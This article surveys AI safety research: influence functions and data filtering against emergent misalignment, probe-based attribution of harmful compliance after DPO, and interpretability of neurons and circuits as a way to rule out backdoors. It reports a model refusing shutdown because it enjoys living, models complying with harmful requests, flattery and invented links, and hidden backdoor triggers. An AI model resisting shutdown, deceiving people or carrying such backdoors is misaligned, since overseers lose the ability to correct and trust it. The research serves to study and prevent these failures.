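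The estimate has the right sign but misses a quarter of the change. It is a first-order estimate, so it uses H, the curvature with all four numbers present, and ignores how removing the 10 changes that curvature. The removal lowers H from 1 to ¾, and dividing 1.5 by ¾ gives the true change of 2. With thousands of examples, removing one barely alters H, so this particular error almost disappears, but it returns when a developer removes a fifth of the data at once.

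Another problem is that the effects of removing single examples don't add up to the effect of removing them together, even if each is estimated perfectly. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. Leaving out only the 3 raises it by 0.33, and leaving out only the 10 lowers it by 2. Adding these changes predicts a mean of 2.33 without either number, but the actual mean is 1.5. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for this kind of work, states that the library's methods assume the effects roughly add up. The assumption fails badly for near-duplicates in a training set, because removing either copy alone might change nothing, while removing both eliminates the behavior.

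### From one weight to 52 billion

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) reached 52 billion with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

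It simplifies the Hessian in several steps.

1. It replaces H with a related table, G, that never has negative curvature, and adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Without this "damping", nearly flat directions would produce enormous estimates.
2. It treats each layer separately, as if a change in one layer's weights had no bearing on another's.
3. Within a layer, it replaces the full table with the product of two small ones. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, the other how the gradients at its outputs do. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces 256 trillion entries to 32 million, and inverting the two small tables is enough to invert their product.
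4. The two small tables also supply a set of directions. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from data instead of relying on the product for it.

Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as the older iterative method, which can take thousands of steps per calculation, and much faster.

In one test case, Grosse and colleagues studied a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown and says it enjoys living and learning. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training passage they found was a piece of science fiction in which a ship's computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the dialogue. The researchers concluded that such role-playing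 comes mainly from imitating similar behavior in the training text, not from sophisticated planning.

That distinction matters a great deal for safety, and we can't draw it from the model's output alone. But the evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining text, and they calculated influence in the pretrained model rather than the fine-tuned one that wrote the dialogue.

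### How well the estimates match retraining

The derivation assumes that training reached the bottom of a single bowl-shaped valley. A neural network's loss is non-convex, with many valleys and ridges, and developers usually stop training before reaching the bottom of any valley. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), stopping early is one of two large sources of error. The other is that the formula describes a model that continues training from its finished weights, whereas real retraining starts over.

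In practice, the formula therefore estimates how the finished model would change if one example counted slightly more while the model stayed close to its current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues expect this estimate to miss larger events in training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. An example that changed the course of training early on could get a low score.

Quirke and colleagues measured the gap by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 400 times on different subsets of the same text. For 50 test passages, they compared the results with the sums of the estimated influences:

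| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backward through every training step, so it doesn't need a bowl-shaped loss or a finished run. Its score shows that the effects of data on a small fine-tuned model are predictable in principle, and that EK-FAC loses most of that information. But the test penalizes weaker methods heavily, because random subsets have similar total influence and small errors can easily reorder them. Such errors matter less to a developer who removes the highest-scoring examples, where the differences in influence are much larger.

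An influential example may also lack the property the developer is looking for. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentences that had a given property, such as reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". They compared the two models to confirm that those sentences had taught the pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find them. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern, and the results varied with the pattern, the model size and the approximation. Because a model can learn a rule from indirect evidence, the scores may still be right when the top ten examples lack the pattern, so reading those examples is a poor way to judge whether the method worked.

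### EleutherAI's test on bad career advice

Retraining is a better check. In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI used it to test influence functions on emergent misalignment. They wanted to know whether all the bad career advice in their data contributed equally to their OLMo model's broader misbehavior.

They first needed a measure of misalignment, φ, that has a gradient, because "being misaligned" doesn't have one. They took scored answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for the same question. This cancels out what all the answers share, such as being in English, and leaves what separates the misaligned ones from the rest.

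Researchers ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model, using 12 combinations of initial parameter values and data order for each condition.

| Fifth of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
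| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard, the black-box baseline, classifies prompts and responses as harmful or harmless. It correctly labeled all the advice as harmful, but its finer ratings were worse than the influence scores at predicting which examples caused the most misalignment. The influence scores were informative across their whole range. Training on only the most influential tenth of the data gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

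These effects are real, but a developer would be disappointed with a drop from 45% to 40%. About 300 examples are enough to misalign this model, so the remaining 4,700 were more than sufficient. The scores also partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task, which may explain some of the effect. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, instead of about 95%.

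Influence functions lose their advantage over black-box methods when the data also contain good advice. With half good and half bad advice, filtering with WildGuard changed misalignment as much as filtering with EK-FAC did. In Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, 6,000 examples of risky financial advice were mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and half of the total was then removed. Misalignment was 18.7% before filtering, 13.9% after random removal, 12.2% with EK-FAC, 2.7% with a probe, and zero when a language model read the examples and chose which to remove. Reading the text is the better method when the cause is visible there, while influence functions are more useful for ranking examples that all look equally bad.

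Influence scores also transfer poorly between models. Paulo and colleagues found that two training runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. A developer can't reliably save money by calculating influence on a small model and applying the results to a large one.

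The researchers also failed to find out what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate the advice for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the user's vulnerability. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to be more influential, but only moderately, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. A developer can use the influence scores to filter a dataset but can't use them to work out how to write a safer one.

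### Replacing the test answer with an internal direction

Standard influence functions usually take a particular test answer as the behavior to explain. This tends to favor training examples that share its wording or incidental topics. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, proposed in February to replace the answer with a direction inside the model. If v is a direction that represents a trait, such as the persona vectors used to forecast the effects of training on a value, and a(x) is the activation when the model processes a test input x, then

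φ(θ) = v · a(x)

The rest of the formula stays the same. It now estimates which training examples make the model represent the trait more strongly, instead of which ones make a particular string of words more likely.

In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon and mentioning identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features to see which topics had contributed to the answer. Standard influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highest. Concept Influence also attributed almost all of the contribution to the malicious half of the training data.

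The researchers then filtered four datasets and retrained models on them. The datasets covered malicious opinions, medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes, and each was half harmless and half bad. Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on all four. Some of that gain may come from not relying on a single test answer, rather than from using the model's internals. Paulo and colleagues addressed the same weakness without using internals, by combining many scored answers.

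Concept Influence is no faster than the standard method, since it still needs gradients and the inverse Hessian. The reported speedup of about 20 times belongs to a much simpler approximation. If we ignore the Hessian and assume that training on one text affects the activations for all texts in the same way, the influence of z becomes roughly

v · (activation for the training answer − activation for the model's own answer)

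Kowal and colleagues call this projection difference. It took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence functions. Leaving out the second term gives the vector filter, v · a(z), which needs only one pass over each example and took 57 seconds. This filter can give a high score to an example that contains nothing new for the model, because it doesn't account for what the model would have written anyway.

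The vector filter did very well on a real set of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning a base model on the whole set raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. On the mathematical mistakes, the filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activation may not point along v even if training on it moves the model in that direction.

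Researchers should therefore not treat the fast method as an approximation of the slow one. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found that gradient-based methods agreed little with methods based on internal states. They conclude that the two kinds capture different notions of influence.

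This is good evidence that the two research programs complement each other. The direction comes from interpretability research, the gradients connect it to the training data, and retraining, which is a behavioral experiment, shows whether the connection is real. None of these steps requires a full theory of the network.

### Goodfire's work on Ai2's open data

Most of these experiments use data that researchers made bad on purpose. Goodfire, the interpretability company that built the probes for reward hacking, has studied ordinary training data published by Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute. Each prompt in the data has a preferred and a rejected response, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

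Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies an unintended flaw in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused to write false information about a competitor before DPO, but afterward it often complied if the prompt also set a format, such as a 50-word limit. The researchers subtracted the activations for the original model's refusals from those for the DPO-trained model's compliant answers, and averaged the differences to get a single direction. They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one along that direction.

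Most of the top pairs contained a harmful or explicit request, a preferred response that complied and a rejected one that refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the behavior by 63%. Swapping the two labels on those pairs reduced it by 78% but also slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing all data from the worst four worked best, reducing the behavior by 84%. The probe beat both a gradient-based method and a language model judge at that scale, although they did better when the researchers removed fewer pairs.

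In a larger study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) aim to find such problems before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to measure which features were more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. They grouped related features, then compared the difference within each topic with the difference elsewhere, because preferred responses may activate more features simply by being longer. If a group of features stands out, they predict that DPO will strengthen the matching behavior.

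They tested this on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 used for OLMo 3. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² of 0.9). For behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, the figure was 58%.

An R² of 0.9 is far better than any forecast of emergent misalignment has achieved, but this problem was easier. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci, using the same kind of features they used for the prediction. The result shows that a model learns what its preference data reward when the prompts resemble those in the data, whereas emergent misalignment appears on prompts unlike those in the training data.

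The method also found behaviors that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes preference pairs that rewarded praise for nonsensical physics theories, although tests of general sycophancy showed almost no change. Other pairs rewarded long lists of web links on sensitive topics, and after DPO the model invented most of its links. Another group rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Most seriously, DPO on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often ones presented as fiction. *Where do LLM values come from* independently reports that DPO made OLMo 3 7B less safe after supervised fine-tuning had made it safer.

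Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. The most reliable method for safeguards changed the reward instead of the data:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty improved refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models from 7 to 70 billion weights while keeping much of the gain in general ability. Inoculation prompting, which had worked well against emergent misalignment, gave no consistent improvement here. For the four behaviors tied to particular prompts, including the physics praise, the best fixes helped on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for invented links, where it was partial.

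Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product. It argues that the method works better than having a language model read the data, because that model has to guess what the trained model will learn. This is plausible for subtle effects, but language model judges have succeeded on mixed data, so the claim needs testing in each case.

### Behaviors that no small set of examples explains

The fish stories show how a cause can lie outside the data under study. Bhalla and colleagues removed the offending pairs with a keyword filter, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write the stories. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. Attribution within one stage can only divide responsibility among that stage's examples.

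Rosser and Lee found the same difficulty with much more common behaviors. They fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and looked for the source of behaviors such as using bold type, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, probes, other activation-based methods and a language model, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

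Only about 0.2% of the examples paired "valid" with a word like "feelings", but removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model use the pairing less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold type. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems also developed the habits, though some were weaker. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned a character with most of these habits, and that almost any assistant-like data brings it out, which fits the persona selection model. If they are right, even a good method could fail to find the responsible examples, because there may be none.

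Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples chosen by a probe or a language model reduced refusal, training on coding problems alone did not produce it, and adding the chosen examples back restored it. Goodfire's biggest successes also involve refusals. Both groups worked with OLMo models, so the pattern may not be general, but it suggests a first test that takes little compute. A developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on unrelated data, and if the behavior still appears, there is little point in ranking examples.

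Tracing a behavior is even harder after reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples as it learns, so removing one early response would change the later ones. The suspected cause of GPT-4o's flattery was a change in the reward signals, which could not be identified directly by ranking training examples.

### Cost and access to the data

Tracing a behavior to fine-tuning data is rarely too expensive. Goodfire estimates that ranking its 378,000 pairs cost about $30 with the probe, excluding the cost of building it, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with a language model judge. Checking the ranking costs more, because each condition needs at least one new training run and preferably several.

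Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to find which pretraining data gave OLMo 3 its ability to reason about people's beliefs and emotions. The data contain about 1.26 billion documents, and the team could analyze a sample of only 5.68 million, less than half a percent. The team had to add up influence by category instead of looking for individual documents. Literature and other writing about personal life had unusually high influence. When the team made the model unlearn the most influential literary documents, its score on social reasoning fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

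Outsiders can trace a behavior to a model's training data only if the developer publishes that data. The most accurate methods also need checkpoints from during training, which Quirke and colleagues note are unavailable for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. For those models, outsiders can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning. Ai2 publishes the data, the checkpoints and the training recipes, and Goodfire's researchers credit this with letting them change one part of the process and measure the effect. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the same materials for their own models and could run these tests internally. For everyone else, funding another fully open model may help more than a better approximation of the Hessian.

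## Explaining a whole network and ruling out hidden misbehavior

A developer can test a model, audit it and trace its known faults to their causes, and still not know whether it contains a mechanism that would make it misbehave on untested inputs. One bad example would prove that such a mechanism exists, but ruling it out requires a claim about every possible input, which only a near-complete theory of the network could support.

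### Why no amount of testing is enough

A backdoor could open when a prompt contains one particular sequence of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A tester who had tried a billion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 in every 10²⁴.

The 3/n bound doesn't help here, because it only limits how often a model fails on inputs like those in the test. A ten-token password almost never comes up by chance, so the bound would be low and correct, but whoever planted the password will type it on purpose. A model might also respond to a trigger that no tester can supply, such as convincing evidence of an event that hasn't happened yet.

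For any finite list of tests, some possible network passes them all but misbehaves on another input, just as networks that fit the same training data can generalize differently. To rule out such misbehavior, a developer has to either rely on assumptions about which networks training tends to produce or examine the weights, which contain every mechanism the network has.

### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

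In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argued for keeping this goal. The piece appeared in December 2025, the same month Google DeepMind's team announced its move away from the goal. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view.

Gao compares mechanistic understanding to a debugger. A programmer can look for a bug by adding print statements, but each one reveals little, and together they can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, which often shows that several assumptions were wrong at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations of a model predict the same outward behavior, as when a model might be scheming.

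Comparing the current tools to a debugger overstates how useful they are. A debugger is useful because a person wrote the program and named its variables. Researchers can already stop a network at any point and read every activation, but nobody has labeled what those activations represent.

Gao's other main argument is that understanding should outlast today's models. AGI will probably look very different from them, and someone who knows why an alignment method works can better predict which changes would break it. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point. A commenter on the essay adds that training a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, whereas developers with full understanding could fix the underlying cause.

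Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones simulated from its written explanation and see whether the model still performs well. They can also check whether a proposed circuit accounts for a behavior. Gao admits that the strictest metrics devised so far give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", so researchers make progress on weaker ones. Gao thinks the zero scores leave plenty of room for improvement. But when every technique scores zero, researchers can't tell whether the goal is ten years away or impossible. They also have little reason to use such a metric, since a more rigorous paper will usually have less impressive results.

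### How researchers check a circuit

Suppose researchers claim that a few parts of a network choose between "is" and "are". The usual check is mean ablation, which means freezing a part at its average activation so that it no longer responds to the input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use it to calculate two scores. Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb:

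faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with everything frozen) / (m of the whole model − m with everything frozen)

completeness = (m with only the circuit frozen − m with everything frozen) / (m of the whole model − m with everything frozen)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't perform the task without it. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything frozen, 4.6 with only the circuit working, and 1.2 with only the circuit frozen, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

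These scores show that researchers have found the right parts, but not that they have described them correctly. Causal scrubbing also tests the description, by making substitutions that should be harmless if it is correct and checking whether the model's behavior stays the same after all of them. If researchers say that a neuron only registers whether a variable holds text, the test replaces its activation with one from any other input where the variable holds text. If they call a part irrelevant, the test gives it a value from a random input instead of its average.

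Even causal scrubbing uses a sample of inputs, so an explanation could omit a backdoor and still get a perfect score if nothing in the sample triggers it. To rule out hidden misbehavior, researchers also need to show that the parts they left unexplained can't do anything harmful on other inputs.

### Training networks with few connections

One way to get simpler circuits is to train networks with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons.

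They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models (ordinary models, with nearly all weights in use) that predicted text equally well. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

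In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. Later, an attention head (a part that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
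3. The head copies the other neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the model should fail on long lists because it averages instead of counting, so the extra tokens dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

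This is the best evidence so far for Gao's two main arguments. Knowing the mechanism let researchers predict a failure on new inputs, and the prediction also held for networks trained in the ordinary way. A tester might have found the failure by trying long lists, but would have had no particular reason to try them.

But the explanation covers only what these parts do on this task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because they looked simple, spent about a day on each, and traced one of the three circuits only in part. They report that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

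Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. They have also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the largest open models have trillions of weights.

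They hope instead to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest building a bridged model for a narrow subject such as deception. This would take less computing power but would no longer cover the whole network.

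Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much of a sparse model people can explain without choosing a task first. They deleted one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the rule kept working on ten new samples of text.

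| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, about 85% of the sampled weights had no reliable short rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does then.

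### The dispute over neurons

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons in ordinary models are readable as they are. If so, researchers don't need specially trained networks or the sparse autoencoders that disappointed Google DeepMind. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these cases have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

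Better tools and newer models explain part of this jump, but the standard has changed too. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had watched it develop would see one function that had expanded, while someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two unrelated functions. Cammarata offers the 90% as a rough guide that depends on choices such as how to count these functions.

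Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran more objective tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in each token's chosen experts, the model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

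They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. A judge model that read only the description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "something about ships" would exclude most random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real values with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. This applies to strong activations, which are easier to describe than weak ones.

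Shone and Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on its triggers doesn't mention John. This helps explain why they found two unrelated contributions at once in only about 1% of cases or fewer, while earlier studies of triggers found so much mixing of unrelated concepts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

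Arora and colleagues showed that neurons can also form small circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or plural verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and leave a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret.

The sharpest reply came on November 28. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's 2.9% figure came from a single model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

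| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Goodfire had also left one always-on expert in its model untouched. With that expert counted, its method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

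Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons explains one choice between two verb forms, whereas inneratom-ai needed 286,000 neurons to preserve nearly everything that goes into predicting the next token, so the two results are consistent. A theory of the whole network has to account for the larger number. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to read the neurons required for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model.

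### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

Neuron descriptions are based on texts that researchers already have, so they can miss hidden misbehavior that would appear on other texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, odd tokens that disrupt a model, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The essay also sensibly proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict a model's behavior better than simply reading the prompt does.

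Working only from descriptions of neurons, Goodfire's agents wrote texts that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. An auditor could use the same method to look for backdoor triggers, starting from a suspicious neuron and working back to an input that nobody had tried. It would work less well if a backdoor depended on several neurons, none of which looked suspicious on its own.

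Explaining neurons one at a time leaves a larger gap, because behavior depends on how they combine. One neuron might represent the absence of supervision and another a chance to copy files. A model can have both neurons and be harmless, since it may only understand these ideas. Whether it acts on the combination depends on the connections between them. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and researchers would also have to examine larger groups and the attention heads, which these neuron studies do not describe. Researchers also lack an agreed definition of what they would be looking for. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still has no clear account of what counts as a circuit or a computation in a network.

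Studying neurons has nevertheless revealed hidden knowledge that ordinary tests can miss. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. The same neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, so they are more useful for finding out what a model still contains than for monitoring it.

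### Parameter decomposition

The units of a network's computation might be neither neurons nor single weights. Parameter decomposition tries to write the full list of weights θ as a sum of simpler lists:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_k

Each P is a component that may involve many weights across the network. A second optimization looks for simple components, only a few of which matter on any given input. Ideally each would correspond to one mechanism, such as recalling a certain kind of fact. Researchers could then list the components and look for a harmful mechanism among them.

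Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable explanations for almost none of the individual weights in their dense models, which supports the motivation for this approach. But they also raise an objection familiar from sparse autoencoders, that the components might reflect the goal of the second optimization more than the model's own computation. Gao still counts the approach among the promising directions for ambitious work.

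### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of which solutions a learning process prefers when many fit the data. This bears directly on the problem that different networks can pass the same tests. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If a network had one weight w and its loss were w², the weights within ε of the minimum would form an interval of width 2√ε, so λ would be ½. If the loss were w⁴, the interval would have width 2ε^¼ and λ would be ¼. The valley of w⁴ is flatter, so more weights in it are nearly optimal. With n training examples, the theory favors the solution with the lowest free energy:

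free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

When two solutions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ is favored and counts as simpler in the theory. If a developer could show that every solution with a hidden backdoor has a larger λ, they would have some reason to think ordinary training avoids such solutions.

Nobody is close to showing this for a language model. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* and the discussion below it report that λ closely matched the known complexity of small networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). A commenter replies that measurements on larger networks aren't robust yet, and that it is unclear how free energy relates to the way developers train networks in practice. Even an accurate λ would be a single number measuring complexity, and nobody could tell from it what the network does.

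AI is now speeding up the mathematics. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that the AI safety startup Resolution formalized the resolution of singularities, a theorem from geometry on which the theory depends. AI agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. This advances the theory's foundations but doesn't yet include a finding about any trained language model.

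### Tiny networks that nobody could fully explain

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple problems. The largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC had also tried hard to understand one with 432 weights, but failed.

That network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to give the position of the second largest. It is right 95.3% of the time. It stores 16 values in a list h, and each new number x changes them:

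new h = max(0, Ah + bx)

A is a table of 256 weights, b has 16, and the table that turns the final h into an answer has 160.

ARC worked out what several of the 16 neurons do. Two of them, p and q, approximately follow these rules:

new p = p + q
new q = max(0, x − (p + q))

If p + q is the largest number so far, the new sum is that number plus any amount by which x exceeds it. The sum of the two neurons is therefore always the largest number seen, or zero if every number was negative. ARC explained three more neurons in a similar way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and small errors in each approximation add up.

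ARC wants an explanation of a network to let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as running it on random inputs would for the same amount of computing. An explanation of a network with ten weights that picks the second largest of two numbers meets this standard. A handful of calculations shows that the network fails about once in 13,000 tries, while measuring that failure rate would take tens of thousands of samples. ARC said that doing as well for the network with 432 weights would be a major research breakthrough, and posed it as a public challenge. Readers soon described more of that network's neurons, but a description alone does not meet the challenge.

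ARC's test for "full understanding", called surprise accounting, is stricter still. It adds up, in bits, every coincidence that an explanation relies on but doesn't explain. The analysis of the ten-weight network leaves about 40 bits of coincidence unexplained, including two numbers agreeing to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to produce it. The ten-weight network plausibly passes.

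These results should make us expect a full explanation of a large model to take longer than we previously thought. Tiny networks may be unusually hard to explain for their size, because each weight has to contribute a lot to the computation. But language models can easily do the same tasks, so a full explanation of one would have to include how it does them.

### Calculating failure rates without reading the network

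ARC's planned estimators would calculate failure rates without a person having to follow the explanation. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, describe how developers might use such a calculation. A detector C marks each of the model's outputs as catastrophic (1) or not (0). If M is the model and inputs x come from a distribution D, then

failure rate = average of C(M(x)) over inputs x from D

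One process adjusts D to raise this rate while another trains M to lower it. If developers estimate the rate by sampling and no sampled input causes a catastrophe, the estimate is zero and doesn't indicate how either process should change D or M. Developers could instead calculate a small positive estimate from the weights and use it to find which changes would raise or lower the rate.

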